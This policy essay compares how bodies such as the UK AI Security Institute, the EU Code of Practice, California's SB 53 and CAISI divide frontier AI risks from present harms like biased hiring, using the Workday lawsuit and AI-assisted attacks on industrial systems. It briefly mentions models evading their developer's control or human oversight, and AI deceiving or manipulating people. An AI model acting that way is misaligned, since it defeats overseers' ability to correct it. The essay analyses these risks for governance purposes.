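# How AI Risks Are Divided Among Institutions: Frontier Risks, Discrimination and Misinformation

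## Two groups of AI risk and the kinds of body that deal with them

Artificial intelligence can harm people in many ways, and no single institution deals with all of them. Some public bodies concentrate on dangers from the most capable AI systems, such as large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Others deal with discrimination, false information and similar harms from AI in ordinary use. This division developed without an overall plan, from employment law older than AI, diplomacy, and a dispute among researchers. People still disagree about which harms belong in which group.

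Two cases show the difference. Between 2017 and 2023, Derek Mobley, an American, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with software from Workday, a maker of personnel systems. Every company rejected him, often immediately or in the middle of the night, and he inferred that software had made the decisions. He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging discrimination based on age, race and disability, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Workday calls the claims false and says its customers control their own hiring, and no court has yet decided who is right.

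The other case concerns the power supply. Five US agencies for intelligence, cybersecurity, policing, energy and the environment (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI to write scripts to target programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run machinery in factories, waterworks and power plants. Energy was among the sectors most targeted. The agencies called this "not a theoretical risk", though they judged that the attackers were still scouting and practising, and aimed to cause disruption later.

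*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change every few releases. *Frontier risks* are the severe, large-scale dangers that come from these models, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of human control. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid is one example. *Present harms* are those already documented in use, such as unfair ranking of job applicants, and misinformation is usually included among them. Scripts aimed at industrial controllers already exist, so the word "present" can mislead if it suggests that frontier risks lie only in the future.

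### How the groups differ

Researchers test for hiring bias by submitting matched résumés under names that suggest a different race or sex, then comparing the callbacks. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of fourteen language models, each model scored 24,024 pairs of résumés in the test for racial bias. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, was the only one to favour White-coded names. It did so by 2.12 percentage points, the same direction of bias that field experiments had found among human employers. In later models the direction reversed. A well-documented harm can therefore change from one model to the next, and a regulator who relied on the 2023 result would now be looking for the wrong pattern. The audit also tested models on their own, which is not quite the same as testing the products that employers buy.

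Testers can't run a comparable experiment on a working power grid, so they build imitations. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reported on a trial by the security company Frenos, which gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Across 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Being at the frontier did not by itself predict success, since three that Frenos counted as frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, less than the best foreign open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at 36.2%.

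The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has models carry out attacks inside simulated networks, rather than only plan them. One simulation, "Cooling Tower", involves the technology that runs industrial plant. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at first failed to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI warns that the results do not show how a model would fare against a defended network.

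The case for worrying about frontier risks therefore rests heavily on laboratory tests, with some early signs of real-world use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this an "evidence dilemma" in the second *International AI Safety Report*. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The dilemma is less acute for discrimination, because applicants have already missed out on jobs.

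Scale does not separate the two groups neatly. Workday speculated that hundreds of millions of people might be eligible to join Mobley's case. Judge Rita Lin replied that if so, this was because the alleged discrimination was so broad, and that breadth was no reason to leave people uninformed. A screening tool harms applicants one at a time, and the total harm can be enormous without any single large event. A grid attack, by contrast, is a single event that can cut power to everyone on the network at once, and the five US agencies warn of effects that cascade into supply chains and dependent facilities.

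The victims also differ. A blackout affects everyone connected to the grid, and they notice it, whereas biased screening harms people of a particular age, race, sex or state of health, who may never learn of it. Mobley had to infer it from the hour at which the rejections arrived.

AI hacking ability is also advancing much faster than courts decide cases. AISI tracks the length of hacking task that the best models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models beat both trends. These figures are rough because only six tasks in the test set take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them. In the courts, Mobley filed suit in February 2023, and in June 2026 the judge was still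 ruling on which claims could go forward.

Mobley is moving slowly, but it can rely on existing law. Its claims of bias rest on three federal statutes, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (race), the Americans with Disabilities Act (disability) and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (age), and on California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. In June 2026 Lin let the California claim proceed even for applicants who live outside the state, because Workday designs and runs its tools there. She also allowed a disability claim and dismissed a race-based one. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, and *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) treats the American and European rules as converging on the view that discrimination in recruitment is a harm regulators can act on.

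Breaking into a power grid is illegal, but it is harder to say what duties the company that built the model an attacker used has to anyone. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for frontier models, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described most such risk management as still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to make parts of it a legal requirement.

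### A contested line

Misinformation is hard to place in either group. Before Ireland's presidential election of 2025, a fabricated video circulated in which the candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw. The harm is documented, and making such a video does not require the most capable model. Yet *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for the China-based World Internet Conference, cites the video as an example of a frontier risk. It lists false information as one of five families of frontier risk, alongside crime, failures of critical systems, slow social change and catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks "at the frontier" and dropped bias and privacy, but kept a chapter on influence and manipulation.

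Misinformation is hard to classify because the harm from any one false video is ordinary and present, while the cost of producing persuasive material in bulk falls as models improve. People who focus on the victim will group it with discrimination, while those who focus on the trend in capability will group it with cyberattacks. Placing it among the present harms is a convention, which is useful only as long as nobody mistakes it for a finding.

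The definition of the frontier is also unsettled. The usual definition covers only general-purpose models, but Qiao and colleagues include the best specialised models and the software agents that people build on them. A system trained solely to find security flaws would therefore count only under their definition. Since a single general-purpose model can both rank résumés and write attack code, the two groups of risk can be separated only by kind of consequence, if at all. Qiao and colleagues in effect sort their responses this way, with fast containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly, long monitoring for those that build up slowly, and testing before release where the damage would be hard to reverse.

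### What four kinds of forum can do

A *forum* here is any standing body or recurring meeting that assesses, discusses, tests or regulates AI risks. Its *remit* is the set of risks, systems and tasks it has the authority or instructions to deal with. Forums differ in their remits, and at least as much in what they can do about the risks within them.

Governments at a diplomatic summit can agree on a statement, make promises and commission work. The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 is a recent example, in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. A summit cannot inspect or fine a company, and a government that breaks its promise faces embarrassment at most. Summits have little power, but they do have some effect. The *International AI Safety Report* exists because the governments at Bletchley asked for it.

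That report comes from a scientific panel, the kind of forum that produces assessments. Over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no specific policy recommendations. They exert influence through what they treat as established and what they leave out. They left the topics they dropped in 2026 to other assessments, including that of a newer United Nations panel.

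AI safety institutes test and advise. Britain's AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until the government changed its name and remit in 2025, has evaluated frontier models since November 2023 in areas that its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as "critical to national security and public safety". It uses the results to help governments prepare, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for businesses. It gets access to some models before their public release, as it did with Mythos Preview. But AISI is not a regulator, so if a model completes Cooling Tower, the institute can tell ministers and publish the score but cannot order the developer to hold the model back.

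Regulators can investigate companies and either punish them or ask a court to do so. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) investigates complaints of discrimination at work and can sue private employers, who may then have to pay compensation or change their practices. The commission sided with Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In April 2025, however, President Donald Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory of *disparate impact*, under which a practice can be unlawful because it excludes one group disproportionately, whatever the employer intended. The theory is particularly useful in cases about software, because a program has no intentions to prove. The order did not repeal the statutes, and private plaintiffs such as Mobley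 can still go to court, but the EEOC can make much less use of its legal powers against this kind of discrimination.

In these examples, the institutions' powers are not well matched to the risks. The panel and the institute concentrate on frontier risks and have good access to evidence, but they cannot compel anyone to act. The commission can take employers to court over a present harm, but has instructions not to use the tool best suited to algorithms. Counting institutions to see which group of risks governments favour will not reveal this mismatch.

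### The dispute between "AI safety" and "AI ethics"

Researchers divided the subject before governments did. AI ethics has had two main conferences since 2018, and its papers deal largely with injustice and tangible harm. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Much of its work appears in preprints and blog posts from laboratories and is meant to anticipate dangers from growing capabilities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) finds that few papers in either field engage with the other, and describes a struggle over scarce attention, preparedness and money. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), safety researchers treat the alignment of AI with human purposes as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

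The dispute became public and diplomatic in 2023. The British government limited the Bletchley summit to the safety of frontier models because, it said, other international forums already covered other subjects. Civil society groups thought powerful companies were taking over the idea of safety, and most of those in London met separately at the British Library because they had not been invited to the summit. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* recounts that US Vice President Kamala Harris, in a speech that week, asked about an elderly man whom a faulty algorithm removes from his healthcare plan: "is that not existential for him?"

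The ethics case rests partly on the moral argument in Harris's question and partly on limited resources. Talent, funding and attention are finite, so whatever goes to improbable catastrophes is unavailable for harms that are already happening, mostly to marginalised people. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* added a political argument, that talk of an all-powerful machine benefits the companies by attracting investment and weakening arguments for regulating the industry.

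Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replies from the safety side that the worse a possible disaster, the more improbable it must be before anyone may safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price suggests that figure as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk where the whole species is at stake. The burden of proof then falls on those who would dismiss the danger. One objection is that such a rule would forbid almost anything, given a frightening enough story. Price grants that the objection has force when probabilities are tiny, but answers that those claimed for AI are far from tiny.

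An agency can use Price's principle to decide whether to take a danger seriously, but not how to divide its inspectors' time. Price accepts that choices about time and money remain, and argues for a community that works on both kinds of risk. The resource argument depends on the *distraction hypothesis*, the claim that attention to existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival) reduces attention to present harms. This is a factual claim that could be true or false whatever one thinks of the philosophy. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how institutions behave. The questions are who decides that a body will deal with one risk and not another, how a body with many risks in its remit chooses among them, and whether either group of risks loses attention because of the other.

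## How national remits come to include or exclude a risk

Governments rarely take a full list of AI's dangers and hand them out one by one. They write conditions, and a body deals with a case only if the case meets them. Four kinds of condition recur in British, European and American texts, and each works as a filter:

1. The capability of the system, usually measured by the computing power that went into training it.
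2. A list of named risks.
3. A severity threshold, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money.
4. A political instruction, in which a minister or president tells a body what to work on or what to leave alone.

Few bodies use all four. Where a body uses several, a case has to pass each one, so a risk can fall outside a remit even if nobody judged it unimportant.

### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

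Computing power is the easiest filter to apply because a developer knows how much was used to train a model before anyone uses it. It is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the thresholds. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10^23 FLOP have basic duties on technical documentation and copyright. At 10^25 FLOP, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it against theft and attack. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, starts ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and applies most of its duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislators eventually adopted much the same test.

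Because of that factor of ten, about eighteen models fell in the EU's top tier in May 2026 but only three reached California's, according to a CSIS count based on estimates from the research group Epoch AI. The three above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The count is probably too low. All three models date from 2025, and the newest ones from Anthropic and Google are missing, presumably because outsiders cannot estimate their training compute well enough.

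Computing power is only a proxy for danger, and cheap models can be dangerous too. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, SB 53's stricter predecessor, in September 2024, one of his reasons was that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that reportedly cost only $6 million, though the experiments leading up to it cost far more. New York's legislators responded by drafting a separate tier for "distilled" models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones, then dropped it. A Michigan bill would cover models that cost over $5 million in computing, provided the developer had spent $100 million on models in the past year. The EU is more flexible, because its AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose models, can designate a model below the threshold as posing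 systemic risk. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general propose something similar, subject to new legislation, but that provision was later dropped.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of scholars for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and noted that a law could count users instead of FLOP. The choice matters for present harms because a hiring tool that screens millions of people might meet a threshold based on users but not one based on computing power.

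Discrimination has no particular connection with the scale of a model's training. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) reports that Amazon gave up an automated hiring system in 2015 after finding that it excluded women. The system had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and was tiny by today's standards. GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model that favoured White-coded names in the audit of fourteen language models, probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, which would put it below the EU's top tier as well. A compute filter can be a sensible way to find models that might help with a biological weapon but nearly useless for finding biased ones.

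### Britain: a minister's instruction

Britain's AI Safety Institute started with a remit limited by how capable an AI system was, but hardly at all by the kind of risk it posed. In a speech on 26 October 2023, published by the UK government as *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Rishi Sunak promised that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". The government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, issued a week later at the Bletchley summit, repeated the promise and gave humanity's complete loss of control over AI as the extreme case.

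The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the details in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper it presented to Parliament. The institute would concentrate on the most advanced systems, and its early evaluations would "likely" cover capabilities that malicious people could exploit, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Under societal impacts, DSIT listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and damage to democracy. It expected existing harms to increase as AI spread through society, and thought some testing would have to happen after release, using records of how people used the models and what had gone wrong.

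On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the UK's Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle needed no legislation to make these changes because the institute was part of his own department, and its remit can be changed again by another announcement.

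Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, that his department was already dealing with bias and free speech. His examples were the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning methods of checking that AI systems are trustworthy before people rely on them.

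Neither example replaces a testing institute. The Fairness Innovation Challenge was a grant competition worth a few hundred thousand pounds, and one of its four winning projects tackled bias in CV screening. But when a grant-funded project ends, nobody has a continuing duty to examine new models. Assurance helps companies that want to check their systems. It's also hard to see how either deals with freedom of speech, and Kyle named no other body that would. The letter didn't mention misinformation, which Sunak had raised alongside bias.

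Kyle's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement to Parliament on the same day, was milder in tone. He wrote that the institute's work did not "centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, and that the new name reflected priorities its staff had always had.

Critics did not accept that nothing had changed. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the scope of its AI institute. The government had previously committed to tackling a range of social harms through that institute, and he could not tell whether it still planned to address them. He also warned that, after scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, neglecting bias could turn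 the public against AI, which the government wanted people to adopt.

*AI Safety Institute rebrand is a 'downgrade' of ethics standards*, a UKTN report, includes a different complaint from Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact. He said that security and transparency reinforce each other, and that if the government stopped paying attention to the data that goes into AI models, the largest internet platforms would make the decisions about that data instead. This is a stronger argument than a plea for more work on bias, because the same examination of a model's training data might reveal both a prejudice and a security flaw. However, it does not establish that one institute has to look for both.

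The department replied that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute", and that it remained committed to tackling bias by supporting regulators and the market. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination in a box headed "Evaluation Priorities". Meyer (2025) also reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had invited grant applications on these subjects. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. That may well be true of how most of its staff spent their time, but the published remit had included bias until a minister removed it.

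Meyer thought the institute had also dropped the risk of AI escaping human control, and saw the change as Britain aligning itself with the Trump administration. Both countries had declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration that same week. His political reading is plausible but hard to prove. His claim about loss of control turned out to be wrong. Kyle warned in his letter of risks "from the models themselves", and the research agenda AISI published on 6 May 2025 included a section on loss of control.

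The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* shows how officials turned Kyle's instruction into a working list. They considered whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced capabilities made it worse, and whether a government research body was best placed to work on solutions. Six domains came out of this:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, which covers research that could also help someone build a weapon
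- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience
- human influence

Bias is not one of the domains, but the list is much broader than the word "security" suggests. In the human influence domain, researchers study whether AI can persuade, deceive or manipulate people. That work has continued, and in June 2026 AISI published a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. Societal resilience includes the mass circulation of AI-generated content, so part of the misinformation problem returned to the remit under another name. In this domain, the agenda also prioritises sectors where people encounter AI "in ways that they cannot necessarily control or consent to". Automated hiring fits that description, but the agenda then lists risks such as overreliance, unstable markets and disruption to jobs.

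Britain's remit also includes some present harms, such as fraud and sexual abuse imagery. Criminals don't need the best available model to commit fraud or make such imagery. Since 2025, the remit has depended less on whether a harm is present or future than on whether it fits under security or crime rather than fairness or speech.

Recent events have led the institute to focus more on autonomous systems. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published in October, says the institute was testing the latest generation of models and working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods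 have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

The institute depends on companies' goodwill even for the risks it covers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot legally compel a company to share a model. Adding bias back to its remit would allow it to look for bias but would give it no new power to make anyone fix it.

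### The EU: a broad definition and a short list

The EU's AI Act defines *systemic risk* by three conditions. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the companies that build on a model and sell the result. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

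The definition covers fundamental rights, which in EU law include freedom from discrimination. A recital to the Act (an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but imposes no duty) also gives harmful bias, discrimination and disinformation among its examples.

Legislators left the practical detail to a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that refuse, as Meta did, still have to obey the Act itself. The chapter on safety and security contains a list of four risks that every signatory with a model in the top tier must assess:

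- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Discrimination is missing from the main list of risks. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination, but in the third, of March 2025, the drafters moved it to an optional list. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission that companies would now be free to ignore risks to rights and democracy that legislators had meant to cover. Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation, left the drafting process.

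The final text is a compromise. Besides assessing the four named risks, a signatory must conduct a structured search for others, and fundamental rights are one of the broad types of harm it must consider. If the company concludes that its model poses a systemic risk of discrimination, it must assess and reduce that risk just as it would for cyberattacks. CSIS therefore counts fundamental rights among the risks the Code covers, and contrasts this with American state laws, none of which includes them. But while every signatory must assess the risk of cyberattacks, it has the same duty for discrimination only if it has decided that its own model poses a systemic risk of it.

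Much of the disagreement is about the words "specific to". Those who favour the short list can argue that discrimination is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because it also arises from small models, spreadsheets and human managers. The same Act has other rules for systems that make decisions about people, and on this view the Code would only repeat them less well. The opposing argument is that thousands of products may be built on one frontier model. Bias in the model then affects all of them, and the companies building those products can do little about its training.

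The narrow reading fits the definition's opening words better but the rest of it less well, since legislators would be unlikely to have listed fundamental rights if they thought no general-purpose model could threaten them at scale. Manipulation also fits slightly awkwardly on the same list as biological weapons, because people misled each other in large numbers long before AI. The best argument for listing it is the trend in capability, since nobody has shown a similar trend for bias in hiring.

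Under the Code, a company with no prior plan for discrimination might still have to report a serious case of it, provided somebody traces the harm back to the model. CSIS sets out the deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which run from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

### California: fifty casualties or a single applicant

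SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines a compute filter, a list of risks and a severity threshold. The law defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

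Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The approach has spread, and CSIS found that every American frontier bill it studied covers weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control. It also found that SB 53 was the first to add loss of control. The vetoed SB 1047 had a lower financial threshold of $500 million and an additional category for grave harm to public safety. Californian legislators have therefore narrowed their definition, partly to get a bill the governor would sign.

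Discrimination fails these tests however large the losses. Suppose a biased hiring tool led employers to reject 20,000 people for jobs paying $50,000 a year. Those people would lose $1 billion in wages in the first year, but wages they never earned are not damaged property, thousands of separate rejections are not a single incident, and ranking a candidate unfairly is not on the list of things the model must have done. Changing the $1 billion threshold would therefore not bring discrimination within the definition.

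California has separate rules for that harm. Regulations from its Civil Rights Council, which took effect in October 2025, spell out how the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act applies to automated decisions at work. They cover any computational process that makes or helps to make an employment decision, from a simple scoring formula to a system built on a frontier model. They apply regardless of how much computing power the system uses or how many people it harms, so a single rejected applicant can bring a claim. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and a court may consider whether, and how well, a company tested its tool for bias. The regulations also extend to an employer's "agents", which can include an outside company that screens applicants for the employer. Derek Mobley's case against Workday includes a claim under the same Act.

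Legislators had this division in mind before they passed SB 53. In a background paper for a May 2025 hearing, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described automated decision systems as "relatively simple tools" that used past data to make narrow predictions and posed concrete, common dangers. It described frontier models as capable of a broad range of tasks, with dangers that were "speculative and remote" for the moment but possibly catastrophic. Both descriptions have since become less accurate. The committee also divided the risks by technology, so a hiring tool built on a frontier model fits both categories.

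A document's political origin can also narrow its scope. Bommasani and colleagues focused on frontier models because they understood the governor's request that way. They said openly that they had left out AI's effects on jobs, the environmental impact of data centres and much of the detail on misuse. Once a report like theirs has helped to shape a law, readers can easily mistake it for a survey of everything California should worry about.

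### Washington: CAISI and the words in a framework

The United States also renamed its federal testing body in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards and does not regulate AI companies. The department told CAISI to be the industry's main point of contact for testing, to develop voluntary standards, and to concentrate on demonstrable risks to national security such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. As well as looking for dangers in American models, CAISI was to assess foreign AI systems, including for possible hidden malicious behaviour, and to help resist foreign rules the government considered burdensome for American companies.

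CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers, which by mid-2026 included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, the White House considered requiring a government review before companies released the most capable systems. But the order President Trump issued in June made participation voluntary. CAISI's reach therefore depends on its security-based remit and on the cooperation of the companies whose models it tests, much as the British institute's does.

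The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It treats managing harmful bias as one feature of trustworthy AI. In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* recommended that NIST revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

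This instruction is narrower than it may appear. It does not mention discrimination or harmful bias, and much of the framework's text on diversity is about the make-up of the teams that manage AI risks. NIST could follow the instruction fully and still keep the passages on harmful bias. Because the framework is voluntary, deleting text from it would not make any discriminatory act lawful.

Dropping a subject from NIST's framework could still have practical effects, because companies use the framework as a checklist and a subject that isn't on it is easier to skip. Some legislators have also written the framework into law. Under a Texas statute in force since January 2026, a company accused of a violation can defend itself by showing that it substantially complied with NIST's companion guide for generative AI. That guide has separate entries for harmful bias and for the integrity of information.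 If NIST cut either entry, companies in Texas could qualify for the defence while doing less.

The administration is still interested in what AI systems tell people. The same plan called for federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", and for CAISI to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party positions. CAISI did so in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, and reported that the company's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American comparison models. A tester could call this work on misinformation, but it stayed within CAISI's remit because the administration classed it as a matter of national security.

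### One biased hiring tool

Suppose a software company uses another developer's frontier model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and its developer earns billions of dollars a year. Employers in Leeds, Lyon and Sacramento buy the tool, and it regularly ranks women over fifty below equally qualified younger men. The table shows how each set of rules treats this case.

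| Rules or body | System's capability | Named risks | Severity | Political instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Passes | Fails | Fails: no mass casualties or property damage | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Passes | Not among the four; the developer may identify it | Must be a large-scale risk | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Passes | Not among the six domains | Arguable | Fails: told not to focus on bias |
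| CAISI | Passes | Outside its main security work | No fixed threshold | Fails: told to focus on national security |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | No filter | Passes: recruitment is on the list | No minimum number of victims | Legislators have delayed the start |
| California's civil rights rules | No filter | Passes: sex and age | One applicant is enough | None |
| Britain's Equality Act 2010 | No filter | Passes: sex and age | One applicant is enough | None |

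The capability filter does not catch this case anywhere, and the bodies that know most about frontier models have no duty to take it up. The duties fall on the companies that sell and use the tool.

In Sacramento, the employer is responsible under the state's civil rights rules, and the software company may be too if it counts as the employer's agent. An applicant can complain to the state's Civil Rights Department or go to court. Federal law also forbids discrimination based on sex and age, but because of the president's order on disparate impact, the applicant might have to make a disparate impact claim without the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's help.

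In Lyon, the software company will have most of the duties once the postponed high-risk rules apply. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's summary of the rules, the company must assess and reduce risks, use high-quality data to limit discriminatory outcomes, explain what the system can and cannot do, arrange for human oversight, and show that the product conforms before putting it on the market. The employer must then monitor how the tool works in practice. A national authority would normally supervise the product. The AI Office would have that power if the same company had made both the model and the tool, but here different companies made them. French and European equality law already applies.

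In Leeds, the applicant can bring a claim against the employer under the Equality Act, usually in an employment tribunal. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the regulator for discrimination law, can also investigate. The AI Security Institute may have had access to the underlying model for weeks before release, and its researchers may understand the model better than anyone in the tribunal, but they have no duty to look for this bias.

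The model's developer has the fewest duties concerning the bias, although it is the only company that can retrain the model. In the EU, it must give the software company technical documentation, and it must assess the risk of discrimination if it has itself identified that risk as systemic. SB 53 adds no duties concerning bias. The software company can change its instructions to the model, adjust the rankings or switch to another supplier. It has to test the tool again whenever the developer releases a new version of the model, because the new version may be biased against different people.

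## How summits and scientific panels have divided the subject

The developer of a frontier model answers mainly to the government of the country where it is based, but people all over the world use its products. Since 2023, governments have tried to deal with some of the resulting problems at AI summits in Bletchley Park (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Switzerland is to host the next in Geneva in 2027. No treaty defines the summits' purpose. Each host sets most of the agenda, and the scope has changed a great deal between hosts.

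### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration mainly about the "frontier" of AI. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They mentioned disinformation as something frontier models might amplify, and included bias in a long list of wider concerns, along with fairness, privacy and human rights.

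China signed that declaration but did not take part in the next day's meeting. According to a UK government statement (2023), the leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and discussed working together to test the next generation of models for "national security, safety and societal risks". So Bletchley already had a larger group that agreed on principles and a smaller one that talked to the companies about testing.

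The same ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration at Seoul six months later. The title of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) suggests how far the subject had widened by then, but ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative still agreed to work together on thresholds for "severe" frontier risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* cites models that help people make or use biological and chemical weapons as an example, and MLex (2024), a news service on regulation, mentions models that evade human oversight. Chinese officials attended the ministers' meetings, but China did not join the agreement. Companies also promised at Seoul to present frameworks for managing severe risks in time for the Paris summit.

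*Countries agree to develop AI risk assessment thresholds* (DataGuidance, 2024) reports that the ministers' statement at Seoul stressed the need to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks. The statement included present harms, but ministers attached no task to them, such as deciding what level of discrimination would be unacceptable.

France divided the Paris summit into several tracks, on subjects such as culture and the future of work. About sixty governments and international bodies signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information, and mentioned human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity. On frontier risks, they mostly praised what the Bletchley and Seoul summits had achieved.

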